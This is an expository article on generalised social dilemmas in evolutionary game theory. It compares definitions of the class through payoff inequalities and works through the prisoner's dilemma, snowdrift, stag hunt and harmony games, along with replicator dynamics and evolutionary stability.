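# Generalised social dilemmas: when cooperators lose to defectors in evolutionary games

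## Cooperators, defectors and the payoff matrix

Evolutionary game theory is the mathematical study of how behaviours spread or disappear in a population when the success of each depends on what others are doing. Much of it concerns cooperation. A cooperator helps others at some loss to itself, and a defector accepts help without giving any. Defectors may take over even when a population of cooperators would be better off than a population of defectors. Games with this conflict between individual and group interests are called social dilemmas.

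The best-known social dilemma is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting whatever the other does. Generalised social dilemmas form a wider class, which authors define in different ways. *Strategically influencing an uncertain future* assumes three things: players always prefer their co-players to cooperate, defectors earn more than the cooperators in the same group, and cooperation by everyone pays more than defection by everyone. These assumptions do not require that a player gain by switching from cooperation to defection. Earning less than a defector is easy to confuse with having something to gain by defecting, because both are true of a cooperator who meets a defector in the prisoner's dilemma.

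### The four payoffs

In the simplest games, two players meet and each either cooperates or defects. Four payoffs then describe the game. The table lists them for the player whose behaviour is shown on the left.

| | Meeting a cooperator | Meeting a defector |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperator earns** | R | S |
| **Defector earns** | T | P |

The game is symmetric, meaning that both players have the same options and payoffs, so one table serves for both. The letters R, S, T and P come from the prisoner's dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* explains them as the "reward" for mutual cooperation, the "sucker" payoff of a lone cooperator, the "temptation" of a lone defector and the "punishment" for mutual defection. These names can mislead in other games, where T may not tempt a player to defect, so it is safer to treat the letters as labels for the four cells.

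A standard example is the donation game. A cooperator incurs a cost c to give the other player a benefit b, where b > c. A defector incurs no cost and gives no benefit. Two cooperators earn R = b − c each, and two defectors earn P = 0. When a cooperator meets a defector, the cooperator earns S = −c and the defector earns T = b. The payoffs are ordered T > R > P > S, which makes the game a special case of the prisoner's dilemma, as *Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment* (2026) notes. *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (2026) describes the game as the benchmark for testing how cooperation evolves. The benefit has to exceed the cost because otherwise two cooperators would earn no more than two defectors.

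With b = 3 and c = 1 the table becomes:

| | Meeting a cooperator | Meeting a defector |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperator earns** | 2 | −1 |
| **Defector earns** | 3 | 0 |

A story in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy fits these numbers. Bill has a blue cap but would prefer a red one, and Rose has a red cap but would prefer a blue one. Each can keep their cap or give it to the other. Suppose both value their own cap at 1 and the other's at 3. If they swap, each gains 2. If only Rose gives, she loses 1 and Bill, who now has two caps, gains 3.

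Unlike Bill and Rose, the players in an evolutionary model usually do not decide what to do. Each simply has a strategy. Hofbauer and Sigmund (2003), in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, describe the subject as the study of whole populations of such players, in which strategies with high payoffs spread. Payoffs therefore represent success in leaving copies of a strategy. Maynard Smith and Price (1973), in *The logic of Animal Conflict*, measured the payoff of a fight by its contribution to an animal's reproductive success. In Sigmund (2011), *Introduction to Evolutionary Game Theory*, strategies spread biologically by inheritance, but also culturally by social learning, where people imitate those who do well. A payoff of −1 is a deduction from the success an individual has from the rest of its life. Saying that a player "prefers" a partner, or "would gain" by switching, is shorthand for comparing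 these payoffs and implies no deliberation.

### Three comparisons in one table

Cooperators and defectors both earn more when their partner cooperates. Each row of the payoff matrix holds the player's own behaviour fixed and changes the partner. A cooperator earns 2 with a cooperator and −1 with a defector, while a defector earns 3 with a cooperator and 0 with a defector. The difference is 3 in both cases, which is the benefit b. This pattern, R > S and T > P, is called partner preference.

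In a mixed pair, the defector earns 3 and the cooperator earns −1. These payoffs are in opposite corners of the table because the players differ both in what they do and in whom they meet. The difference of 4 equals b + c, since the cooperator bears the cost c and the defector receives the benefit b. We call the condition T > S the mixed-pair loss, and its size is T − S.

Comparing payoffs down a column shows what a player gains by switching from cooperation to defection while the partner's behaviour stays the same. Against a cooperator, defection earns 3 and cooperation earns 2. Against a defector, defection earns 0 and cooperation earns −1. The gain is 1 in both cases, which is the cost c that a defector avoids. A gain against a cooperator (T > R) is often attributed to greed and a gain against a defector (P > S) to fear, and either one tempts the player to switch. The two gains are equal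 only in games like this one. Taylor and Nowak (2007), in *Transforming the Dilemma*, call this property "equal gains from switching" and show that games without it behave in more varied ways.

The cooperator in a mixed pair earns 4 less than the defector but could gain only 1 by defecting, because both players would then earn 0 and it would not collect the defector's 3. The remaining 3 points of the gap would close because its partner would lose the gift. In symbols, T − S = (T − R) + (R − S), or 4 = 1 + 3. Taking 3 points from a partner does not raise the player's own payoff, and it can help the player's strategy spread only if the partner is also a rival.

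The literature sometimes groups these comparisons together. In *Human cooperation*, Rand and Nowak list T > R, P > S and T > S as three ways in which an incentive to defect can arise, and count a game as a cooperative dilemma if R > P and at least one of the three holds. Listing the inequalities separately is useful, but T > S is an odd sort of incentive, because no player can get from S to T by changing only its own behaviour.

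### Where the idea of a social dilemma comes from

In *Social Dilemmas*, the psychologist Robyn Dawes (1980) defined a social dilemma as a situation in which each individual receives more for defecting than for cooperating, whatever the others do, yet all are better off if all cooperate than if all defect. This definition does not compare the cooperator's payoff with the defector's in a mixed pair. Van Lange and colleagues (2013) name Dawes as one of the first to coin the term formally, and add that researchers have since defined it in various ways.

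Dawes took his examples from the news of the 1970s. During pollution alerts in Eugene, Oregon, the authorities asked residents to cycle or walk. Each resident did better by driving, since one car hardly affects the air, but the resulting smog left them all worse off than if they had all left their cars at home. A laboratory version, the "give some" game, is close to the donation game. Each of five players may keep $8 or have the experimenter give $3 to each of the other four. Each player receives $12 if all give and $8 if all keep, but whatever the others do, a player earns $8 more by keeping than by giving.

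In a two-player game, the first of these properties means that T > R and P > S, and the second means that R > P. Each inequality compares payoffs that the same player could receive. Dawes deliberately avoided comparing different players' payoffs in the same encounter, because it is hard to weigh, for example, a driver's convenience against a cyclist's discomfort from breathing exhaust.

Biologists adopted the term with a change of emphasis. In *Models of cooperation based on the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Snowdrift game*, Doebeli and Hauert (2005) call the prisoner's dilemma a social dilemma because natural selection favours defection, even though a population of defectors has a lower average payoff than a population of cooperators. Dawes's concern also loses much of its force in biology, because offspring or imitators provide a common unit and selection works by differences in success between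 individuals. It is therefore meaningful to ask whether T exceeds S in an evolutionary model. Whether the answer affects what evolves is harder to say, because that depends on how the individuals meet and compete.

### From payoffs to a population

The usual starting point is a well-mixed population, in which any two individuals are equally likely to meet. Rand and Nowak make explicit that the assumption also means every individual is equally likely to compete with every other.

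Let x be the share of cooperators in a very large population of this kind. A player of either type then meets a cooperator with probability x and a defector with probability 1 − x, so the average payoffs are

f_C = xR + (1 − x)S for cooperators, and

f_D = xT + (1 − x)P for defectors.

In the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, the payoffs are f_C = 3x − 1 and f_D = 3x. Both rise as cooperators become more common, because either type gains 3 from meeting a cooperator. Defectors get 1 more than cooperators at every value of x.

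The standard rule for turning payoffs into change is the replicator equation. In words, a strategy's share grows at a rate equal to the difference between its own payoff and the average payoff in the population. The average here is xf_C + (1 − x)f_D, and cooperators differ from it by (1 − x)(f_C − f_D). Multiplying this rate by the share x that is doing the growing gives

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(f_C − f_D).

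Cooperators increase when they earn more on average than defectors (f_C > f_D) and decrease when they earn less (f_C < f_D). The factor x(1 − x) affects only the speed of this change. It is largest when the two types are equally common and zero when one is absent, because individuals cannot copy a strategy that nobody uses.

In the example, dx/dt = −x(1 − x), so the cooperators die out from any mixed starting point. *Prisoner's Dilemma on Real Social Networks* (2020) illustrates this with a run that begins with 95% cooperators and ends with everyone defecting. With the numbers used here, the ratio of cooperators to defectors shrinks by a factor of about 2.7 per unit of time, so a population that starts at 95% cooperators reaches 50% after 2.9 units and 5% after 5.9.

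The average payoff in the population is 2x, so it falls steadily from 1.9 to 0.1 over the same period, even though the strategy with the higher payoff is always spreading. Average payoff is also proportional to the rate of cooperation in repeated donation games, so *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* can express one as a percentage of the other.

In this calculation, cooperators die out because a player gains 1 by switching to defection. The equation does not include the defector's lead of 4 over the cooperator it meets. In a very large population, a defector's partner is only one of its many rivals, so lowering that partner's payoff has no noticeable effect on the competition.

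### Resistance to invasion

The replicator equation describes how a population changes over time. The older concept of an evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS), introduced by Maynard Smith and Price, concerns only whether a population in which everyone behaves alike would stay that way. Roughly, a strategy is an ESS if no mutant strategy would do better once most of the population uses it. Under their exact definition, the resident strategy must earn more against itself than any mutant earns against it. If a mutant earns the same, the resident must earn more against the mutant than the mutant earns against itself.

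Defection passes this test in the donation game because, among defectors, a resident earns 0 and a rare cooperator earns −1. Cooperation fails it because a rare defector among cooperators earns 3, while the residents earn 2. Both parts of the definition compare two strategies' payoffs against the same opponent, which are in the same column of the table, so they never compare T with S. This reasoning assumes an infinitely large, well-mixed population, and Taylor and Nowak warn that in a finite one, selection may not protect an ESS.

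The 1973 paper also contains a clear case of a strategy that loses its encounters and spreads nonetheless. Maynard Smith and Price wanted to know why animals of the same species so seldom fight to the death, and they simulated 2,000 contests for each pairing of five fighting strategies. "Hawk" always attacks dangerously and stops only when it is seriously injured or its opponent retreats. "Mouse" never does, and retreats at the first dangerous attack. Winning was worth 60 points, a serious injury cost 100, and a short contest brought up to 20 points for time and energy saved. The average payoffs for these two strategies were:

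| | Meeting Mouse | Meeting Hawk |
|---|---|---|
| **Mouse earns** | 29.0 | 19.5 |
| **Hawk earns** | 80.0 | −19.5 |

If Mouse is the cooperator and Hawk the defector, both strategies earn more against a Mouse than against a Hawk. When the two meet, Mouse earns 19.5 and Hawk earns 80.0. Mouse still increases in a population made up almost entirely of Hawks, because nearly every opponent is a Hawk, and Mouse earns 19.5 against Hawks while Hawks injure one another and average −19.5. In a population of Mice, a rare Hawk has the advantage, earning 80.0 while the Mice earn 29.0.

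The three comparisons can thus give different results in the same game. For example, a player may be sure to lose to a defector and still gain nothing by becoming one. How much the loss matters to evolution depends on who plays whom and who competes with whom.

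## The inequalities that define the class

There are 24 possible rankings of the four payoffs if no two are equal. In half of them, two defectors earn more than two cooperators, and it would be odd to call the less rewarding behaviour cooperation. Authors narrow down the other half with further inequalities. Five conditions recur in their definitions:

| Condition | Inequality | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
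| Mutual cooperation beats mutual defection | R > P | Two cooperators each earn more than two defectors do |
| Partner preference | R > S and T > P | Both types earn more when they meet a cooperator |
| Mixed-pair loss | T > S | A cooperator earns less than the defector it meets |
| Temptation to switch | T > R (greed) or P > S (fear) | A player gains by changing to defection against at least one type of partner |
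| Efficient full cooperation | 2R > T + S | Two cooperators earn more in total than a mixed pair |

R > P and partner preference together justify calling the strategies cooperation and defection. Peña and Nöldeke (2023), in *Cooperative Dilemmas with Binary Actions and Multiple Players*, count an action as cooperative only if it meets both conditions. They allow some ties, so their definition includes cases such as the volunteer's dilemma, where one cooperator is enough to provide a benefit for everyone and R equals S. Because the game is symmetric, partner preference also means that a player who switches from defection to cooperation raises its partner's payoff, from P to T if the partner defects and from S to R if the partner cooperates.

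### The five games

With strict inequalities, R > P and partner preference allow five rankings of the four payoffs. The highest payoff must be T or R, because both exceed P, and R exceeds S. If T is highest, R comes second, and P and S can follow in either order. If R is highest, T must still exceed P, but S can lie below both of them, between them or above them.

Partner preference alone rules out most payoff rankings, leaving six. Adding R > P removes only one more, T > P > R > S, a game often called deadlock. Players in deadlock would all rather meet a cooperator, but a population of defectors would earn less if everyone switched to cooperation.

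The table gives an example of each of the five games. R is always 4 and P is always 1, so only T and S vary.

| Game | Ranking | T | S | Gain from defecting against a cooperator (T − R) | Gain from defecting against a defector (P − S) | Defector's lead in a mixed pair (T − S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | T > R > P > S | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Snowdrift | T > R > S > P | 5 | 2 | 1 | −1 | 3 |
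| Stag hunt | R > T > P > S | 3 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 3 |
| Prisoner's delight | R > T > S > P | 3 | 2 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Harmony | R > S > T > P | 2 | 3 | −2 | −2 | −1 |

The prisoner's dilemma combines greed and fear: defection pays against either type of partner.

The snowdrift game, also called chicken, has greed without fear. The name "snowdrift" comes from a story about two drivers whose road is blocked by snow. Each wants the other to shovel, but would rather shovel alone than stay stuck.

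The stag hunt, or assurance game, has fear without greed. Two hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, while either can catch hares alone. Neither gains by abandoning a partner who is helping with the stag, but a hunter who doubts the partner will help does better hunting hares. Here, T > P means hares are easier to catch when the other hunter is after the stag.

In the prisoner's delight and harmony, a player earns more by cooperating, whichever type of partner they meet. The two games differ only in which member of a mixed pair earns more, so a classification based on greed and fear does not separate them. *The fitness landscape of social norms in social dilemmas* (2026) uses such a classification and labels games with neither greed nor fear "no dilemma". Cremer, Reichenbach and Frey (2009), in *The edge of neutral evolution in social dilemmas*, call these games by-product mutualism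 and count them as social dilemmas, because their definition requires T > S but does not require a temptation to defect.

### Why temptation implies losing to defectors

The defector earns more than the cooperator it meets (T > S) in four of the five games, including all three with a temptation to switch. For those three, the result follows from partner preference, which means that R > S and T > P. If greed is present, then T > R, so T > R > S. If fear is present, then P > S, so T > P > S. The proof does not use R > P.

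It also shows that the defector's lead always exceeds what a player could gain by switching, as in the donation game. The lead exceeds the gain by R − S against a cooperator and by T − P against a defector, and partner preference makes both differences positive.

The proof uses a different half of partner preference for each kind of temptation, and the result can fail if either half is missing. For example, take R = 4, P = 3, S = 2 and T = 1. Fear is present, because defecting against a defector earns 3 and cooperating earns only 2. But when a cooperator meets a defector, the cooperator earns 2 and the defector earns 1. The proof fails because it requires T > P, and here a defector earns 1 with a cooperator and 3 with another defector.

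These payoffs could describe two systems of measurement. Two metric users work together best, two imperial users do nearly as well, and a mixed pair makes serious mistakes, more of which harm the imperial user. Imperial users have reason not to switch while everyone around them uses imperial units, so a population may get stuck with the worse system. But imperial users do not exploit metric users and would rather avoid them.

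The other half of partner preference, R > S, is needed for greed. With S = 4, T = 3, R = 2 and P = 1, a player gains by defecting against a cooperator, but the cooperator in a mixed pair still earns more than the defector. Both types do best with a partner unlike themselves, as they might when a job requires two different roles.

The proof also relies on the symmetry of the game. *Fairness over Equality* (2026) gives the conditions for social dilemmas separately for two agents whose payoffs may differ. Greed or fear then makes each agent's T larger than its own S, but an agent receives these two payoffs in different encounters. Suppose one agent's payoffs are T = 4, R = 3, P = 2 and S = 1, and the other's are ten times as large. Each agent always earns more by defecting. But if the richer agent cooperates and the poorer one defects, the cooperator earns 10 and the defector earns 4.

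### Losing without being tempted

The converse is false in the prisoner's delight, where a cooperator earns less than any defector it meets but would earn even less by defecting. This happens easily when people share the benefits of work but not its burdens.

Suppose two households use the same unpaved track. Each can spend a day filling potholes, which costs it 1 and is worth 2 to each household. If both work, each earns 2 + 2 − 1 = 3. If only one works, it earns 1 and the idle household earns 2. If neither works, both earn 0. When only one works, the idle household earns more than the working one by exactly the cost of the work, because both benefit equally from the repairs. Yet a household always earns more by working than by staying at home. It earns 3 instead of 2 if its neighbour works, and 1 instead of 0 if its neighbour is idle.

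If a day's work is worth only 0.75 to each household, the payoffs become R = 0.5, S = −0.25, T = 0.75 and P = 0. The game is now a prisoner's dilemma, and each household gains 0.25 by staying at home whatever the other does. The idle household's lead over a working neighbour is still 1, so the same lead can occur whether cooperating is always or never a household's better choice.

A large enough lead does guarantee a temptation, though. Adding the two gains from defecting gives

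(T − R) + (P − S) = (T − S) − (R − P).

If the defector's lead exceeds R − P, the advantage of mutual cooperation over mutual defection, the sum of the gains is positive, so at least one of them must be positive. On the track, R − P falls from 3 to 0.5 when the work becomes less valuable, while the lead stays at 1. A lead smaller than R − P does not determine whether either gain is positive, because greed may be present while fear is absent, or the reverse.

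*Social dilemmas in multistrategy evolutionary potential games* (Szabó and Bunth, 2018) reaches a similar conclusion by splitting the payoff matrix into parts. One part contains what the players would earn if they always shared their income equally, in which case individual and common interests coincide. Another, the antisymmetric part, moves (T − S)/2 from the cooperator to the defector in a mixed pair and leaves the total unchanged. In the model, players revise their behaviour one at a time and usually choose the option with the highest payoff against their neighbours. Dilemmas arise when the antisymmetric part is strong enough to change the equilibrium that players tend to settle into. They may then all earn less than they would in the other equilibrium.

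The prisoner's dilemma, the prisoner's delight and harmony in the table of five games illustrate this, because T + S is 5 in all three. If a cooperator and a defector split their combined payoff equally, each would get 2.5 and the three games would be identical. Cooperation would then always be the better choice, giving 4 rather than 2.5 against a cooperator and 2.5 rather than 1 against a defector. Transferring 0.5 from the cooperator to the defector produces the prisoner's delight, and transferring 2.5 produces the prisoner's dilemma. In harmony, the defector transfers 0.5 to the cooperator. Defection becomes the better choice only when the transfer to the defector exceeds 1.5, so that the defector gets over 3 more than the cooperator.

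### When full cooperation is the best outcome

Authors differ most on the condition 2R > T + S, which is equivalent to R − S > T − R. A player who defects against a cooperator gains T − R and lowers the partner's payoff by R − S, so the condition holds when the harm exceeds the gain. Someone who cared equally about both players' payoffs would then never defect against a cooperator.

In the stag hunt, the prisoner's delight and harmony, R is larger than both T and S, so the condition holds automatically. It can fail in the snowdrift game and, as Rand and Nowak point out, even in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose that T rises from 5 to 11 in the prisoner's dilemma in the table. A defector now gains 7 from defecting against a cooperator, while its partner loses only 4. If a share x of the population cooperates and individuals meet at random, the average payoff is

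w(x) = x²R + x(1 − x)(T + S) + (1 − x)²P.

With T = 11, this average is 4 when everyone cooperates and reaches its maximum of 4.375 when three quarters do. Some defection therefore increases the total, but the increase goes entirely to the defectors.

The contests between Hawk and Mouse that Maynard Smith and Price simulated are another example. They form a snowdrift game in which T + S is 99.5 and 2R is 58, because a fight with a Hawk ends quickly and saves both animals time. A population of Mice averages 29.0 points, while one with about 23% Hawks would average 33.8.

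Baumann (2022), in *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence*, does not count games of chicken that fail the condition 2R > T + S as social dilemmas, but Peña and Nöldeke do. They prove that any evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS) short of full cooperation involves less cooperation than the population's best mixture, even if that mixture is not full cooperation. In the prisoner's dilemma with T = 11, selection in a large well-mixed population leads to universal defection and an average payoff of 1, although 4.375 is possible, so individual and common interests still conflict sharply. This seems a good reason to leave 2R > T + S out of the definition for games played once.

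The condition matters more when the same players meet repeatedly. Szabó and Bunth explain that it rules out games in which players would earn most by taking turns to cooperate and defect. With T = 11 and S = 0, two players who took turns would each average 5.5 per round, compared with 4 if both always cooperated, so it would be strange to treat constant cooperation as the ideal.

Peña, Garcia and Handfield (2026), in *Cooperation thrives when moral judgment matches moral conduct*, use the condition in a similar way. They study populations in which people use reputations to decide whether to cooperate. Under the rules that prove most robust, a player in bad standing is supposed to cooperate to make amends. A player who defects instead earns T and stays in bad standing, then earns S in the next round while regaining good standing. Following the rules earns R in both rounds, so defecting earns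 less in total if 2R > T + S. Peña and colleagues treat this inequality as a restriction on the dilemmas they study, not as part of the definition.

Peña and colleagues rescale payoffs so that the highest is 1 and the lowest is 0. This leaves two free payoffs, so each game is a point on a plane. The restriction excludes a quarter of the area that prisoner's dilemmas occupy on this plane and half of the area that snowdrift games occupy.

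The condition 2R > T + S even excludes the standard snowdrift game. Suppose clearing the road is worth b to each driver and requires labour with a total cost of c, which the drivers split equally if both shovel. Then R = b − c/2, T = b and S = b − c, so 2R equals T + S exactly. Full cooperation still gives the highest average payoff under random meetings, because any defectors will sometimes meet each other and stay stuck. Peña and Nöldeke therefore use 2R ≥ T + S as the exact test of whether full cooperation is best in the prisoner's dilemma and the snowdrift game.

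### Comparing the definitions

Dawes's 1980 definition is the strictest. It requires R > P and both greed and fear, and only the prisoner's dilemma satisfies it.

In 2002 the sociologists Michael Macy and Andreas Flache proposed a broader definition, which requires R > P, R > S, 2R > T + S, and either greed or fear. *The fitness landscape of social norms in social dilemmas* draws on it, and Xu, Braud and colleagues (2026) list the same four conditions in *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games*. The list does not include T > P, so it admits the measurement game with R = 4, P = 3, S = 2 and T = 1. That game also fits Xu and colleagues' description of a stag hunt, R > P > S with T no larger than R. Omitting T > P does little harm in a paper that discusses only familiar examples, but it would undermine any general claim that cooperators in a social dilemma lose to defectors.

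Rand and Nowak define a cooperative dilemma as a game with R > P and at least one of T > R, P > S and T > S, a definition that goes back to Nowak's *Evolving cooperation* (2012). Eight of the twelve rankings with R > P satisfy it. Only one of the eight, R > T > S > P (the prisoner's delight), qualifies through T > S alone. Rand and Nowak call every qualifying game except the prisoner's dilemma a "relaxed" cooperative dilemma, in which some cooperation can evolve without any special mechanism. This is an understatement for the prisoner's delight, where cooperation is always the better choice.

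For two players, the assumptions of *Strategically influencing an uncertain future* amount to R > P, T > S and partner preference. They allow the same four named games as Nowak's definition but exclude all rankings that violate partner preference.

Peña and Nöldeke consider definitions based only on payoff inequalities either too restrictive or too permissive. They call a game a social dilemma if it has an ESS that differs from the social optimum, the level of cooperation with the highest average payoff. A cooperative dilemma is a social dilemma in which one action is cooperative in their sense. The measurement game is a social dilemma because everyone may get stuck with the worse system, but not a cooperative dilemma, because neither action is cooperative in this sense.

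For two players, a game with a cooperative action is a cooperative dilemma exactly when greed or fear is present. Peña and Nöldeke show why by dividing the effect of a little more cooperation on the average payoff into two parts:

w′(x) = (f_C − f_D) + [x(R − S) + (1 − x)(T − P)].

The difference f_C − f_D is what an individual gains by cooperating. The expression in square brackets is what its partners gain, and partner preference makes it positive. Without greed or fear, the individual gain is never negative, so the average payoff increases with cooperation and full cooperation is the only ESS. With greed or fear, at least one ESS has less than full cooperation. It may consist entirely of defectors, who would earn more if they all cooperated. Otherwise, it is a mixture in which cooperators and defectors earn the same payoff (f_C − f_D = 0). More cooperation would still raise the average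 payoff in this mixture because the partners would benefit.

In larger groups, this agreement between payoffs and equilibria can fail, because a game may contain some temptation to defect and still have full cooperation as its only ESS.

The table shows which two-player games each definition admits when no two payoffs are equal.

| Definition | Prisoner's dilemma | Snowdrift | Stag hunt | Prisoner's delight | Harmony | Rankings without partner preference |
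|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dawes | Yes | No | No | No | No | None |
| Macy and Flache; Xu and colleagues | If 2R > T + S | If 2R > T + S | Yes | No | No | Two |
| Nowak; Rand and Nowak | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Four |
| *Strategically influencing an uncertain future* | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | None |
| Peña and Nöldeke; Peña and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | None |

Authors who start from equilibria use different tests for a social dilemma. Stark (2010) speaks of a social dilemma when an equilibrium is not Pareto efficient, meaning that some other outcome would be better for at least one player and worse for none. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) uses the price of anarchy, which compares the best total payoff available with the total at a Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing only their own behaviour.

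These tests can disagree about the snowdrift game. With R = 4, T = 5, S = 2 and P = 1, one player defecting while the other cooperates is a Nash equilibrium. The two players earn 7 in total, while two cooperators would earn 8. But the defector would get 4 instead of 5 under mutual cooperation, and the equilibrium is Pareto efficient. *Competitive exploration in structured environments* (2026) distinguishes collective dilemmas, in which the total could be higher, from Pareto dilemmas, in which each player could also be better off. In its model, two agents choose whether to explore a distant site, and most of the strict dilemmas are conflicts of interest, in which no other locally stable equilibrium would benefit both agents.

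This difficulty is milder in a well-mixed population, because nobody has a fixed role. The ESS of the same snowdrift game is an even mixture of cooperation and defection. Everyone then averages 3, compared with 4 under full cooperation.

Definitions based on equilibria focus on whether something goes wrong, which is presumably what most people mean by a dilemma. Their drawback for evolutionary theory is that an ESS depends on the population as well as the payoffs. A change in who meets whom can remove a bad equilibrium without changing any of the four payoffs, so the same encounter might be a dilemma in one population but not in another. Payoff inequalities give a fixed starting point for studying such changes.

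The best case for keeping T > S in a definition is that losing to a defector may have an effect of its own, even though the inequality adds only a game in which nobody is tempted to defect. *Effects of sampling interaction partners and competitors in evolutionary games* (2018) compares the usual replicator model, in which competing individuals do not play each other, with one in which they always do, and finds that the change invariably favours defectors in social dilemmas. If the loss does have its own effect, it should be easiest to see in the prisoner's delight, the only one of the five games in which cooperators lose to defectors without any temptation to defect.

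## Large well-mixed populations

Under the replicator equation, cooperators increase when their average payoff f_C exceeds the defectors' average payoff f_D. Subtracting one from the other gives

f_C − f_D = x(R − T) + (1 − x)(S − P).

Each bracket is the difference between two payoffs in the same column of the payoff table. Cooperating rather than defecting changes a player's payoff by R − T if it meets a cooperator, which happens with probability x, and by S − P if it meets a defector, which happens with probability 1 − x. Selection in a large well-mixed population therefore depends on greed (T − R), weighted by the frequency of cooperators, and fear (P − S), weighted by the frequency of defectors.

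### Four outcomes

As x rises from 0 to 1, f_C − f_D changes linearly from S − P to R − T. If neither endpoint is zero, their signs determine which of four outcomes occurs. *Analysis of Multilevel Replicator Dynamics for General Two-Strategy Social Dilemmas* (Cooney, 2019) also sets out these four cases.

| Rare cooperators | Rare defectors | Outcome | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decrease (S < P) | Increase (T > R) | Defection wins | Prisoner's dilemma |
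| Increase (S > P) | Increase (T > R) | The two types coexist | Snowdrift |
| Decrease (S < P) | Decrease (T < R) | Whichever type starts above or below a threshold wins | Stag hunt |
| Increase (S > P) | Decrease (T < R) | Cooperation wins | Prisoner's delight, harmony |

In the snowdrift game and the stag hunt, the line crosses zero at

x* = (P − S) / (R − S − T + P),

where cooperators and defectors earn the same.

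Suppose that in the snowdrift game, getting home adds 4 to each driver's payoff and clearing the road subtracts 2, split equally if both drivers shovel. Then R = 3, S = 2, T = 4 and P = 0. If a fraction x of the population cooperates, cooperators average 2 + x and defectors average 4x, so the two are equal when x* = 2/3. Cooperators have the higher payoff and increase when their share is below this value, and they decrease when it is above, so the population settles at two-thirds cooperators from any mixed starting point, with an average payoff of 2.67. If clearing the road subtracts 3 instead, the share of cooperators falls to 40%.

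In the stag hunt, suppose a stag is worth 10 to each of two hunters who cooperate, and a hare hunter gets 3 whatever the other hunter does. Then R = 10, S = 0 and T = P = 3. Stag hunters average 10x and hare hunters always get 3, so x* = 0.3. This equilibrium is unstable, so a population with 31% stag hunters ends up hunting only stags, and one with 29% ends up hunting only hares. If hares were worth 6, the threshold would rise to 60%.

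### Changing who wins a mixed pair

T and S both appear in f_C − f_D, but they have different weights. Defectors receive T when they meet cooperators, which happens with probability x, while cooperators receive S with probability 1 − x. The weights are equal only when x = 1/2, and then

f_C − f_D = ½[(R − P) − (T − S)].

Even in this case, the defector's lead matters only in comparison with R − P.

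A simple change to the payoffs shows that the lead has no effect of its own. Adding a constant h to R and T, the payoffs from meeting a cooperator, and a constant k to S and P, the payoffs from meeting a defector, raises both averages f_C and f_D by hx + k(1 − x). Their difference stays the same, and so does dx/dt, so the population follows the same path at the same speed. The argument requires both types to meet the same mix of partners equally often, and it can fail on networks where some individuals have more partners than others.

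In the prisoner's delight with R = 4, S = 2, T = 3 and P = 1, a cooperator earns 1 less than a defector it meets. Adding 1.5 to the second column gives S = 3.5 and P = 2.5. The cooperator then earns 0.5 more than the defector, which makes the game harmony. Mutual cooperation still beats mutual defection, and both types still earn more when they meet cooperators. In both games, f_C − f_D is 1 at every value of x, so cooperators take over equally fast whether they earn less or more than the defectors they meet.

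The same method can make cooperators earn more than defectors in mixed pairs, in a game where cooperators die out. Adding 6 to the second column of the prisoner's dilemma with R = 3, S = 0, T = 5 and P = 1 gives S = 6 and P = 7. In a mixed pair, the cooperator now earns 6 and the defector 5. But a player still gains 2 by defecting against a cooperator and 1 by defecting against a defector. In both versions f_C − f_D = −1 − x, so cooperators die out.

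### What happens to the average payoff

The change does greatly affect the population's welfare. In the original prisoner's dilemma, the average payoff falls from 3 under full cooperation to 1 under full defection. In the altered game, it rises from 3 to 7. Adding 6 to the second column removes partner preference, because both types now earn more with a defector than with a cooperator: a cooperator earns 6 rather than 3, and a defector earns 7 rather than 5.

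*Interplay of Elementary Interactions Causing Social Traps in Evolutionary Games* (2020) finds the same separation when players follow the revision rule in Szabó and Bunth's model, usually choosing the strategy with the highest payoff against their neighbours. A payoff that depends only on the neighbours' behaviour is the same whichever strategy the player chooses, so it doesn't affect the choice, but it can still determine whether there is a social dilemma. In the donation game, players' choices depend on the cost c, while the benefit b determines whether they would all be better off cooperating.

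With partner preference, a defector who replaces a cooperator harms its partners, and the average payoff falls if this harm exceeds the defector's gain.

As cooperators decline, the average payoff can fall and then partly recover. In a prisoner's dilemma with partner preference where R = 4, S = 0, T = 5 and P = 3, it falls from 4 to a low of 2.875 when a quarter of the population still cooperates, then rises to 3. A lone cooperator among defectors gives its partner an extra 2 but loses 3 itself, so losing the last few cooperators slightly raises the average. Full defection is still worse than full cooperation because R > P.

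The defector's lead, which has no effect on the population's path, turns out to matter for its welfare. The average payoff w(x) changes with the share of cooperators at the rate

w′(x) = (S + T − 2P) + 2x(R − S − T + P).

Twice the cooperators' advantage is 2(f_C − f_D) = 2(S − P) + 2x(R − S − T + P). The two expressions differ by T − S, so

w′(x) = 2(f_C − f_D) + (T − S).

If T equalled S, cooperators would increase exactly when more cooperation raised the average payoff, so selection could never lower that average. When T exceeds S, defectors can spread even though more cooperation would raise the average payoff. This happens whenever the defectors' advantage, f_D − f_C, is positive but less than half of T − S.

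At an equilibrium where the two types coexist, f_C − f_D is zero and w′(x*) is exactly T − S, as Cooney's calculations also show. In a snowdrift game, T is greater than S, so selection always stops at too little cooperation. If 2R < T + S, so that full cooperation is not the best outcome, the average payoff is highest when the share of cooperators is

(S + T − 2P) / [2(S + T − R − P)].

For Hawk and Mouse, this formula gives the 23% Hawks mentioned earlier, with an average of 33.8 points. Selection between the two strategies would instead lead to 57% Hawks, with an average of only 23.6 points.

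Selection can also produce too much "cooperation" if cooperators win mixed pairs. In the game with two complementary roles, where S = 4, T = 3, R = 2 and P = 1, the equilibrium has 75% cooperators, but the average payoff is highest at 62.5%. Cooney suggests that such cases may call into question what "cooperation" means. Partner preference avoids the problem, because a coexistence game that satisfies it always has T > S.

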